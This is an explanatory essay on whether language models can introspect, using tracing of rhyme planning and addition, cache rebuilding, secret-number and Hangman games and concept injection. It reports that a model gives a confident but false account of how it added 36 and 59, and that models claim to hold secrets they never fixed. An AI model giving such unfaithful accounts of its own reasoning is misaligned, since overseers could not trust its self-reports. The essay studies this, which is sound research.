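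When the model writes freely, the plan also affects the words before the planned one. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit". They also had the model write whole new lines for a random sample of 25 poems, with either "rabbit" or "green" injected as the planned word. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases, even where that word did not rhyme. For instance, after a first line about a bot named Claude, the model continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

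The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### How it adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers. To see what each feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

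| Path | Combination it recognises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Together, the two results determine the answer. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number in that range has the right last digit. Here that number is 95, which is 3 away from the estimate of 92, while the next closest candidate, 85, is 7 away. The school method works in sequence because the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column, whereas the model uses the rough estimate in place of the carry.

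The researchers then asked the model for the same sum in conversation. It answered 95 and, when asked how it got that, replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced this answer too and found the same features as before, so the chat setting had not made the model switch to the school method.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate.

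An experiment on academic citations supports the last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature also changed the prediction.

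These interventions confirm that the model uses the lookup, but they don't rule out a carry in parts of the computation the researchers could not interpret. Lindsey and colleagues stress that their diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The evidence against the model's explanation is that a different method accounts for the answer and the researchers found no sign of the method the model described.

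### Why an open route did not help

The model computed the sum at the position just before 95, and the keys and values from that position were still in the cache when it wrote its explanation. Any layer above the one where the estimate first appeared could have read the estimate from the cache. The explanation still described the textbook method, and anyone who saw the digits and knew how schools teach addition could have written it.

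Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever method produced them. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training data. Nothing in this process requires the model's explanations to draw on how it actually adds. In introducing the research, Anthropic compares the model to people, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

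The token-only view is wrong about the architecture, but it may still be a fair description of how models usually explain themselves. The sum shows that a model can have usable access to its earlier computation and still describe it falsely, but it is a single example from one small model, so it can't show how often this happens.

### A true account with the wrong source

The couplet raises the opposite problem. If Claude 3.5 Haiku said afterwards that it had thought of "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it, the report would be true, according to the tracing. But poets often describe their work this way, and a model could repeat the description without drawing on any trace of its own plan. That would not be introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, which requires an accurate report to be caused by the process it describes.

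The planning result weakens one of their reasons for doubting the model's account of how it wrote the elephant poem. They thought a language model was unlikely to do anything like brainstorming or choosing a rhyme scheme, but Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two candidate rhyming words before starting a line. Gemini Pro 1.5 is a different model and may work differently. Their other reason, that the model was probably imitating human accounts, is unaffected, because imitation can produce true statements as easily as false ones. The reply that described brainstorming also described reading aloud, which the model could not have done.

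More detailed questions don't easily solve this problem. Someone could ask the model which other word it had considered, since "habit" was active at the newline but doesn't appear in the couplet. But "habit" is an obvious rhyme for "grab it", so another reader could guess it from the first line. A correct answer would be evidence of access only if the model named its unused candidates more often than a reader with the same text could. Lindsey similarly concludes that, for self-reports in general, conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation, a made-up account that the speaker does not recognise as made up.

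### What newer models can put into words

Later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that some internal states are much easier for a model to report than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a technique called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an internal state disposes the model to say. In the notation used earlier, it computes for each layer

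$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how much a small change to the residual stream at position $t$, after layer $\ell$, changes the final state at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an internal state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual readout gives a ranked list of words. The average covers a thousand prompts and includes later positions. Because the text of each prompt is fixed, a state can influence those positions only through cached keys and values. The lens therefore takes account of what a state can lead the model to say later through the cache.

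The researchers asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers suppressed the states that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently and interpret its input, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. They conclude that the model can report and reason with a small set of representations, and that a much larger amount of its processing happens outside that set.

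This may explain the false account of addition. The lookup for 6 and 9 may belong to the larger, unreportable part, so the model would have to give the textbook method instead. A planned rhyme is more likely to be reportable, because it is a word the model is about to write. Both suggestions need testing, because the tracing and the lens results come from different models. The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a state that means "the sum is near 92", even if the model could report it.

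No answer from a newer model to the same question about addition would show whether it can report its own computation. Anthropic published the two-path account in March 2025, so training data collected after that date may include it. If a model trained on that data answered that it had combined a rough estimate with a last digit, it could be repeating a description of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A better test would change the model's internal state without changing any of the words. Researchers could replace the plan for "rabbit" with one for "green" at the newline, as in the rhyme experiment, then supply the original second line as a prefilled reply and ask the model which word it had been planning. The couplet would still end in "rabbit", so an explanation based on the text would name that word. If the model named "green" more often than it did when the plan was left unchanged, the cached state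 at the newline must have influenced its answer.

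## Deleting the cache and rebuilding it from the text

The test proposed for the couplet replaces the plan for "rabbit" with one for "green" and asks the model about it later. It works only if the altered keys and values remain in the cache until the model answers. In everyday use, a server can delete a conversation's KV cache to free memory while the user is away, then rebuild it from the stored text when the user returns. If nobody has altered the model's states, the user gets the same answer either way. But the answer is directly connected to the states the model had while writing only if the server kept the original cache.

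### One conversation with two histories

Suppose a request ends with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and a newline at position 30. The model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" at positions 31 to 37, counting one token per word. The next day the user asks which other rhyme the model had considered, and the question takes up positions 38 to 50.

If the server has kept the cache, the model computes keys and values only for the 13 new positions. If the server has deleted it, the model processes all 50 positions in one parallel pass and takes its own earlier words as given text. Pakniyat writes the cache as a state that each new token updates:

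$$X_n=\varphi(X_{n-1},\,x_n),\qquad z_n=\eta(X_{n-1},\,x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the token at position $n$, $X_n$ is the cache up to and including that position, and $z_n$ is the set of logits there. The functions $\varphi$ and $\eta$ depend only on the weights. If the model starts from an empty cache, a given sequence of 50 tokens therefore produces exactly one cache and one set of logits, whether the model processes the tokens one by one or all together. Chance affected only the choice of tokens in the original run, and the stored conversation records every choice. So if the state at the newline represented "rabbit" and "habit" the first time, it will do so again, and if the old cache would have led the model to answer "habit", the new one will too.

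Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, compared the outputs of six small models (135 million to 4 billion parameters) with and without a cache. Each model wrote 30 tokens each way, always taking the top-scoring token, and the outputs matched exactly. They argue that the cache saves time but adds no information, because every key and value is a fixed function of a residual stream.

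### Where the equivalence fails

The argument depends on exact arithmetic, the full token sequence, unchanged weights and no interference with the model's states. Any of these conditions can fail in practice.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can matter. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. A model that computes positions one at a time may order its additions differently from one that computes them together. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared runs with and without a cache on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two texts differed within 128 tokens in all 31,500 pairs of runs, even when the models always took the top-scoring token. In 32-bit arithmetic, a shorter test of 32 tokens per run found no differences.

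These 16-bit results are hard to reconcile with the exact match that Qasim and colleagues found. Small errors have more chances in longer runs to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, but most of Chodavarapu and Xu's pairs diverged at the first generated token, so length can't be the whole explanation. They also report very large average differences between the two runs' predictions, though these averages include steps after the texts had diverged. In the couplet conversation, both caches cover the same 50 tokens, so differences in wording can't add to the errors before the answer begins. The errors could still change a close choice in the answer, but the user couldn't learn from that what the model had planned.

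A model also has a maximum context length, and Pakniyat represents longer conversations with a rule that keeps only the most recent tokens. If the limit were 40 tokens, a rebuild of this conversation would start at position 11, and the new state at the newline would lack any information that attention had carried there from the first ten positions. If the provider kept the cache instead, it could delete the entries for those positions while the remaining entries still reflected them. For the same reason, the cache for a summary can hold information that the summary's words don't contain. The rebuilt cache will also differ if the provider has removed hidden reasoning from the stored transcript, or has stored only the text and later splits it into different tokens.

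Developers also update their models, which can leave a conversation with a cache computed by the old weights. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) studies models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which its developer trained further after releasing a preview in April 2026, without changing the architecture or size. The updated model can run on the old cache, but its output may differ from what a rebuilt cache would give. *CacheReforge* (2026) describes the same mismatch after updates to adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model. Its method recomputes only some layers after an update, so a single cache can contain entries from several versions of the model. Only the entries kept from before the update preserve what the model computed while writing, because the updated model computed the others from the same text.

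An experimenter can also change the states directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject a concept while a model processes the first turn of a conversation, leave the text unchanged, and stop the injection before asking about the concept. The concept then remains only in the cache, and rebuilding the cache from the text would erase it. A rebuild would also restore "rabbit" at a newline where an experimenter had replaced it with "green".

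### The states also determine the text

Apart from these exceptions, the text and the weights determine the states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the reverse is almost certain too: different texts lead to different states, even at the last position alone. For two texts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final state at the last position in a model with weights $\theta$, and consider

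$$g(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The two texts share a state when $g(\theta)=0$. Transformers are normally built from real-analytic functions of their weights, meaning functions that a power series describes around every point. This makes $g$ real-analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. $g$ isn't zero everywhere, because one can always construct weights that separate the two texts. Developers start training from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision stays at zero after a finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method. Someone could still deliberately cause a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

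In a search for collisions in trained models, no two of 100,000 texts (about 5 billion pairs) had the same last state in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a text from the residual streams at one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can work from left to right. It tries candidate tokens at position 1 until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to position 2. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens without error, taking about 28 seconds each. SIPIT needs the state at every position. The last state alone determines the text in principle, but the researchers leave extracting it efficiently to future work.

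The result applies only to states produced by text. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains, transformers are invertible only when their inputs are token sequences, not arbitrary vectors. If an experimenter alters a state by injection, it may not correspond to any text.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 100 tokens takes up about 105 million bits. But with fixed weights, the text determines the cache, so the roughly 1,700 bits needed to specify a 100-token text are also enough to specify its cache. The cache is much larger because it stores the results of computation on those 1,700 bits. These results can include information about words the model never wrote. For example, "habit" appears nowhere in the couplet, but the weights and the words up to the newline determine whether the model represented it.

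### What caused the report, and what the cache adds

Anyone with the text and the weights can recompute an unaltered cache, so the cache gives them no new information. It can still cause a model's report, just as someone can recite a phone number from memory even though they could have looked it up.

Rebuilding the cache breaks this causal link. The new state at position 30 depends only on the model's weights and tokens 1 to 30, all of which existed before the model first computed a state there. The old state therefore has no influence on the new one. They match because they are computed from the same tokens with the same weights, just as two people who add the same numbers get the same total.

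The cache can add a great deal for someone who lacks the weights or the time to use them. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) gives an example from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The small model did substantially better when it received the large model's keys and values than when it had to derive them from the residual streams through a learned conversion.

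Other facts about a model's states are easy to guess without running the model. In a 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and others showed Llama 3.1 8B a set of sentences with labels computed from the model's own activations, and it could then label new sentences better than chance. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried the same task with simple classifiers given only the average of the tokens' starting vectors. The classifiers matched or beat the model on labels based on the main direction in which its activations varied.

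They then made a harder version by training the probe that assigns the labels on shuffled data, so the labels had no obvious link to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. Its activations still determined the new labels, but the model could not report those labels.

### Reading a transcript and having written it

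The cache would be the same if another system had written "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and someone had prefilled it as the model's own line. The model would give the same answer in either case when asked which other rhyme it had considered.

If that answer were "habit", it could be true of the model's own states but false as an account of how the line came about. The model may have represented "habit" while reading the newline, even if the other system never did while writing the line.

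### Testing the internality criterion

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report about its internal state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, without passing through the model's sampled outputs. This condition is meant to exclude cases where a model infers from its own strange replies that someone has tricked it into ignoring its safety training. Finally, the model must have represented the fact about its state before putting it into words.

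In the couplet conversation, the original newline state can reach the answer in these ways:

$$\text{cache kept: } h_{30}\rightarrow (k_{30},v_{30})\rightarrow \text{answer}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{30}\rightarrow x_{31},\dots,x_{37}\rightarrow \text{answer}$$

$$\text{cache rebuilt: } h_{30}\rightarrow x_{31},\dots,x_{37}\rightarrow \text{answer}$$

Rebuilding the cache from the text leaves the answer the same, apart from rounding and random sampling of the answer's tokens, but it changes whether the answer can satisfy the criterion. When the cache is kept, the original state can affect the answer through a path that avoids the sampled tokens. Rebuilding the cache removes that path, so the answer fails the criterion.

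Lindsey also says that a description doesn't count if someone could infer it from the model's earlier outputs. Unlike the previous part of the criterion, this condition treats the kept and rebuilt caches alike, but it leaves unclear what else that person has. A reader with only the couplet might guess "habit" but could not tell whether the model had considered it, while a reader with the weights and the full conversation could run the model and find out. This ambiguity matters for reports about states that arise naturally. It matters little in Lindsey's own experiments, because the text contains no trace of an injected concept and nobody could recover it by running the model again.

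### Possible responses

The responses to this problem differ in what they require for access. The table applies each response to a report that does use the keys and values at the newline.

| What access requires | Cache kept | Cache rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| A path from the original state that avoids the text | yes | no |
| The same state, whenever the model computed it | yes | yes |
| A different report if the original state had been different, with every word unchanged | yes | no |
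| An advantage over someone who has only the text | yes | yes |

One can accept that implementation matters. Human memory offers some support for this view. Two people may describe a dinner in the same way, but if one has forgotten it and reconstructs it from photographs, only the other remembers it. The drawback is that a provider's decision about storage would determine whether a model has access to its past, and neither the user nor the model could detect the difference from the conversation.

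A server could also rebuild only part of the cache from the text. For example, it could save the residual streams after layer 16, rebuild the cache for the lower layers from the text, and compute the cache for the upper layers from the saved streams. An original state at layer 10 could then still affect the answer without going through the text, because it helped produce the saved streams, while an original state at layer 20 could affect the answer only through the text.

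Another response counts the recomputed state as the same state, since it is the same vector at the same layer and position and has the same effects. On this view, the model still has access to its earlier state after the cache is deleted. But a model that had only read the couplet in a pasted transcript would compute that state too, and so would have the same access. The model therefore has access to how it processes the text, whoever wrote it. That may be enough for a user who wants to understand the model's dispositions, but not for someone who wants to know how a particular line came to be written.

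Access could also mean counterfactual dependence, as in Lindsey's grounding condition, but the result depends on what stays fixed. If the words before the newline had been different, both caches would have changed with them. If only the state had been different, a report could change only with the kept cache. For the test in which an experimenter replaces "rabbit" with "green", the relevant quantity is

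$$D=P(\text{green}\mid h_{30}\text{ changed},\;x_{1:50})-P(\text{green}\mid h_{30}\text{ unchanged},\;x_{1:50})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model names "green" as its planned word, and the 50 tokens, including the question, are the same in both terms. With a rebuilt cache, $D$ is zero whatever the model can do. With a kept cache, researchers can measure it. This makes it the most useful of the definitions for experiments. Its weakness is that, in ordinary operation, a state never changes while the weights and the words stay the same, so $D$ describes how the model responds to a situation that only an experimenter can create.

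The last option is privileged access, where the model is better placed to know its states than a third party with equal or less computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) connects this to whether a report depends on states hidden from outside observers or on inference from public evidence. Singh and colleagues similarly require that the report depend on internal states that provide more than the input alone. Taken strictly, this would exclude every report based on an unaltered cache, because the input and the weights determine everything in it. Concept injection meets the requirement by design. For natural states, they apply a weaker test by checking whether a simple classifier can find the answer in the input.

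The model's only advantage over an outsider who has both the text and the weights is that it needs less computation to answer. If a conversation has 2,000 tokens and the question has 20, a model with its cache processes 20 positions before it answers, while the outsider must process 2,020. The model loses this advantage when the server deletes the cache. But it had already processed the first 2,000 positions once, and Song and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether that earlier computation should count.

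Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A model uses its own hidden states when it judges whether a review is positive, and nobody calls this introspection. For introspection, they also require the model to represent something about those states, such as that someone has altered them.

### Paths that use both routes

Even if we keep the cache, the influence of sampled tokens is hard to separate from that of cached activations once the model has started writing. The state that predicts a word forms one position before it, and the keys and values at the word's own position already depend on the word.

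| Position | Token | What its keys and values can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | newline | the request and the planned rhyme, before the model has sampled anything |
| 31 | "His" | the sampled word "His", and what attention brings from the newline |
| 36 | "starving" | the sampled word "starving", the words before it, and the plan as earlier positions passed it on |
| 37 | "rabbit" | the planned word, now also present as text |

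When a later position attends to "starving", it can therefore pick up the original plan from a position that also contains a sampled word. If the internality criterion excluded every path through such a position, it would miss many effects that the words alone could not produce. Requiring only that some path avoid sampled tokens would let in nearly any report made with a kept cache, because the architecture provides such paths for every state below the last layer. The criterion should instead depend on whether the earlier state makes a difference that the words do not account for, which $D$ measures by holding all the words fixed.

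As the model writes its report, the report's own words become part of its input. Suppose it answers, "I also thought of habit, because it rhymes with grab it." By the time it writes "because", the word "habit" is already in the text, and any model reading that text could supply the explanation. Only the choice of "habit" could show access to the earlier state, and even that choice follows "I also thought of", after which the model has to name something.

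In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "amphitheaters" into a model, which first denied detecting an injected thought. It then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey counts the trial as a failure because the model could have inferred the concept from the word it had just written.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying the opening of the answer themselves and measuring the probability that the next token is "yes" or "no". At that point, the model has not sampled any words about the injection.

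## Keeping a number or a word in mind without writing it

A user tells a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10, keep it secret and reply only "DONE". The user then asks whether the number is even, whether it is above 5, and finally what it was. The number doesn't appear as a token until that last answer. If the model chose one at the start, it can only be in the KV cache. However, the game is not an ideal test of the cache route, because a transformer can't make a random choice without writing something down.

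### Where chance can enter

Suppose a thousand copies of a model get the same request to keep a number in mind, and all reply "DONE". The text and the weights determine the cache, so all the copies have the same keys and values, apart from rounding. If one copy later answers 3 and another answers 7, the difference must come from sampling after "DONE", because sampling is the only source of chance.

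*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) turns this argument into a procedure. The experimenter runs the game at temperature 0 until the final question and samples only the last answer at a higher temperature. Any variety in the answers must then come from that last step. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating the answer as evidence of an earlier choice "deferred commitment". The mistake is possible even without randomness, because the question "Which number did you choose?" adds tokens, and the model answers from the state it reaches after reading them.

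The argument does not rule out a number that the text itself determines. The wording of the request might lead the model to represent 7, just as the first line of the couplet led Claude 3.5 Haiku to represent "rabbit" before writing it. All thousand copies would then have 7 in mind. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) therefore overstate their claim in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* when they write that an unwritten decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware", which is true only of a decision that could have gone differently after the same text.

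If a model chooses how to word its acknowledgement, the sampled words could also give it some randomness. One copy might write "Okay, I have one" and another "Got it, ask away". Their caches would then differ, and each could in principle hold a different number. An even choice among ten numbers takes $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, which a few freely chosen words can supply. An ordinary reader couldn't guess the number from those words, although someone with the weights might be able to work it out. Requiring the reply "DONE" removes this source of randomness.

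### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the best-known argument that chatbots don't commit to a secret. Its example is twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The paper argues that a chatbot in the first role never settles on an object. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, so every object that fits all the answers so far remains possible. The paper calls these possibilities a superposition, which each new answer narrows.

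They support this with a thought experiment in which the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, and the user regenerates that reply. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

If the object changes, the earlier text did not determine which object the model would name. The model could still have represented one object more strongly than the rest, since sampling sometimes picks a less likely token. If the object stays the same, that is weak evidence that the model had committed to it earlier, because the answers may have left only one obvious candidate, or the model may favour one object only once someone asks. Shanahan and colleagues note that the problem is easy to fix by having the chatbot write the object down as text, either in a hidden monologue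 or in code in the visible conversation.

Consistent answers don't prove a commitment either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host chooses a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. One simulated host had no fixed number. Each turn, it randomly picked a number that fitted all its earlier answers and scored the guess against it. It never contradicted itself, and the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a fixed number.

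### What happens when models play

Real models fall well short of this ideal. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and supplied a fixed acknowledgement for them. They then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and the same for each other number, always in a separate conversation and 200 times per number. A player with one number in mind says yes to exactly one of the ten, so the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1:

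$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"})=1$$

For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.1, because they almost always said no. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total close to 1, at 1.085, but a model that had chosen nothing and said yes to every number 10% of the time would also score 1. The acknowledgement was the same in every trial, so any number in the cache would also have been the same and should have received all the yeses. But GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. When the range was 1 to 3, its total was 2.18, so on average it accepted more than two of the three numbers.

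Huang and colleagues' second test was a long guessing game about the size, weight and other physical properties of a hidden object. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and completed 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. They attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden object. But many of the contradictions must have had another cause, because the model still completed only 27.5% of games without a contradiction when it was told what the object was and how the objects ranked on each property.

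In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used a design that separates these causes better. A model hosted a game of Hangman, in which the player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, they split the game into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives, most of them dictionary words that fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the alternatives.

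The researchers tested reasoning models, which write hidden text before each reply. In one condition they deleted that text after every turn, in another they kept it, and in a third the model kept only short private notes. Each figure below comes from 50 games.

| Model | Hidden text deleted | Hidden text kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
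| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host with access only to the public conversation can't answer from a fixed secret while more than one word still fits that conversation. If two words fit, the host's probabilities for its next reply are the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret, though the rules require different replies. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it doesn't rule out that the host answers from a word the text already determines. But all the branches in the experiment began from the same visible text, so a word determined by that text would have been the same in each. The low scores show that the models rarely answered from such a word.

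Shkolnikov tested two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on ten numbered options. When the prompt told them to choose one secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option about 99.9% probability. They also followed a choice about 99% of the time once they had sampled it into the conversation's history. So these models can stick to a secret choice reliably if it exists somewhere as text.

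The same comparison changes how to interpret a 2026 experiment by Luo and others. They asked a model about its secret at several points in a game and took the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the models had no secret, and almost none when the prompt supplied a secret.

The same failure appeared in ChatGPT Voice when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against it in November 2026. In every game it said that it had picked a number, then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, it said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games it named a number that contradicted most of its answers, and at the end of the other it said that it had forgotten. Five spoken games in Turkish are weak evidence about the strongest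 text models, and some of the errors may be mistakes in scoring the guesses.

Whether a chatbot can properly play a game that involves keeping a number or word secret now depends partly on how a company stores conversations. OpenAI lets developers carry hidden reasoning over to later turns, and newer Claude models keep it by default. A model that writes "my number is 4" in its hidden reasoning can sample a number at random and refer back to it later. The user can't see the number, but the model's later report would still be output-mediated, because the model would be reading a token it had written.

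### Copying a sentence while thinking of aquariums

A word that the prompt supplies avoids the problem of random choice. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence and, while writing it, to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In a second condition, the instruction was not to think about the word. Lindsey then compared the residual stream $h$ at each token of the sentence with a vector $c$ for the word, using cosine similarity:

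$$\cos(h,c)=\frac{h\cdot c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most represented it above the baseline, much as people told not to think of something often think of it anyway. The signal peaked at certain tokens, with no obvious pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as a direct instruction. Sentences that merely mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums", had much less effect.

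The difference between the two conditions appeared mostly in the second half of the network and shrank near the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the final layer, where it could make the model more likely to write the word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by the final layer. Opus 4.1 therefore represented "aquariums" only in earlier layers, where later positions could access it, with essentially no effect on the words the model was writing.

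Lindsey did not ask the models afterwards what they had been thinking about, and the answer would have proved little, because "aquariums" was in the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version without this weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out $3^2-2$. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" in the later layers and "seven" in layers above those. Neither number was in the prompt as a word or a digit, and the model did not write either. So a model can have a number in mind without writing it, if the text determines which number it is.

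### Held, used and reportable

These experiments show that a model can hold content, meaning that researchers can read it from the activations. The model uses the content if changing it alters what the model does. The content is reportable if the model can put it into words when asked, and the best evidence of this is that changing the content changes the answer.

The workspace paper tests a model's reports by changing its internal states. When a prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The researchers then exchanged the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, leaving the rest of each state unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Because they made the swap at every position and read the lens immediately before the answer, the result shows what determined the report at that moment, but not that the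 model had settled on soccer any earlier. Shkolnikov's objection about deferred commitment therefore still applies.

They also tested whether some parts of a representation matter more for reports by splitting each concept's vector into a part built from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they prevented the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to contribute little to naming it.

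A model can also use reportable content in a computation without writing it. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changes the answer to 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on 50 such prompts.

Other tasks separate the three properties more clearly. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. In another test, they used text with lines of a fixed width and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

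| Task | What the lens shows | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" | none: the model goes on in Spanish |
| Name a famous author in that language | "Spanish" | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the text with line breaks in the right place | no numbers | none: the breaks stay where they were |
| Say how long the lines are | numbers | 46 becomes 65 |

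When the model continues the Spanish passage, it holds the word "Spanish" in reportable form but doesn't use it, so it must be relying on some other representation of the language. It also uses information about line length to break lines at the right width, but no number appears in the lens. A model can therefore use information skilfully without holding it in reportable form, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done when it added 36 and 59.

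A model that can report "seven" also doesn't necessarily know that it is thinking of seven. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining the research, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache draw a similar distinction. They find strong evidence that the model makes information available for flexible use, but only preliminary signs that it monitors its own states.

One experiment closely resembles the secret-number game. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought, but they had injected nothing. They then supplied the start of a reply that claimed to have detected one, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" at a comma in the user's question, before the reply began. Injecting other words during the user's turn changed the report, which suggests that the model was partly reading its answer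 from those earlier positions. "Elephant" is the kind of secret that a cache can hold, since every copy of the model that reads the same prompt will represent the same word.

The timing of a question also affects what the cache contains. In another experiment, the researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. When the question was what word would come next, the model correctly continued in the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When the question was about when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was still reading. A question placed after the passage could not have changed the keys and values already cached for the passage. The model would have had to form "past" after reading the question, from information it had stored for another purpose.

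## Disowning a word the model did not choose

In the secret-number games, the model often has no fixed number to report. Lindsey avoids that problem by prefilling the model's reply with an unlikely word, then asking whether the model meant to say it. Before that word, the model had computed which words were likely, and part of that prediction is in the cache. The model could answer by using the cached prediction, or simply by detecting that the word doesn't suit the conversation.

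### The set-up

Lindsey gives a Claude model a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks for the first word that comes to mind. He fills in the model's reply with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models usually answer that it was an accident.

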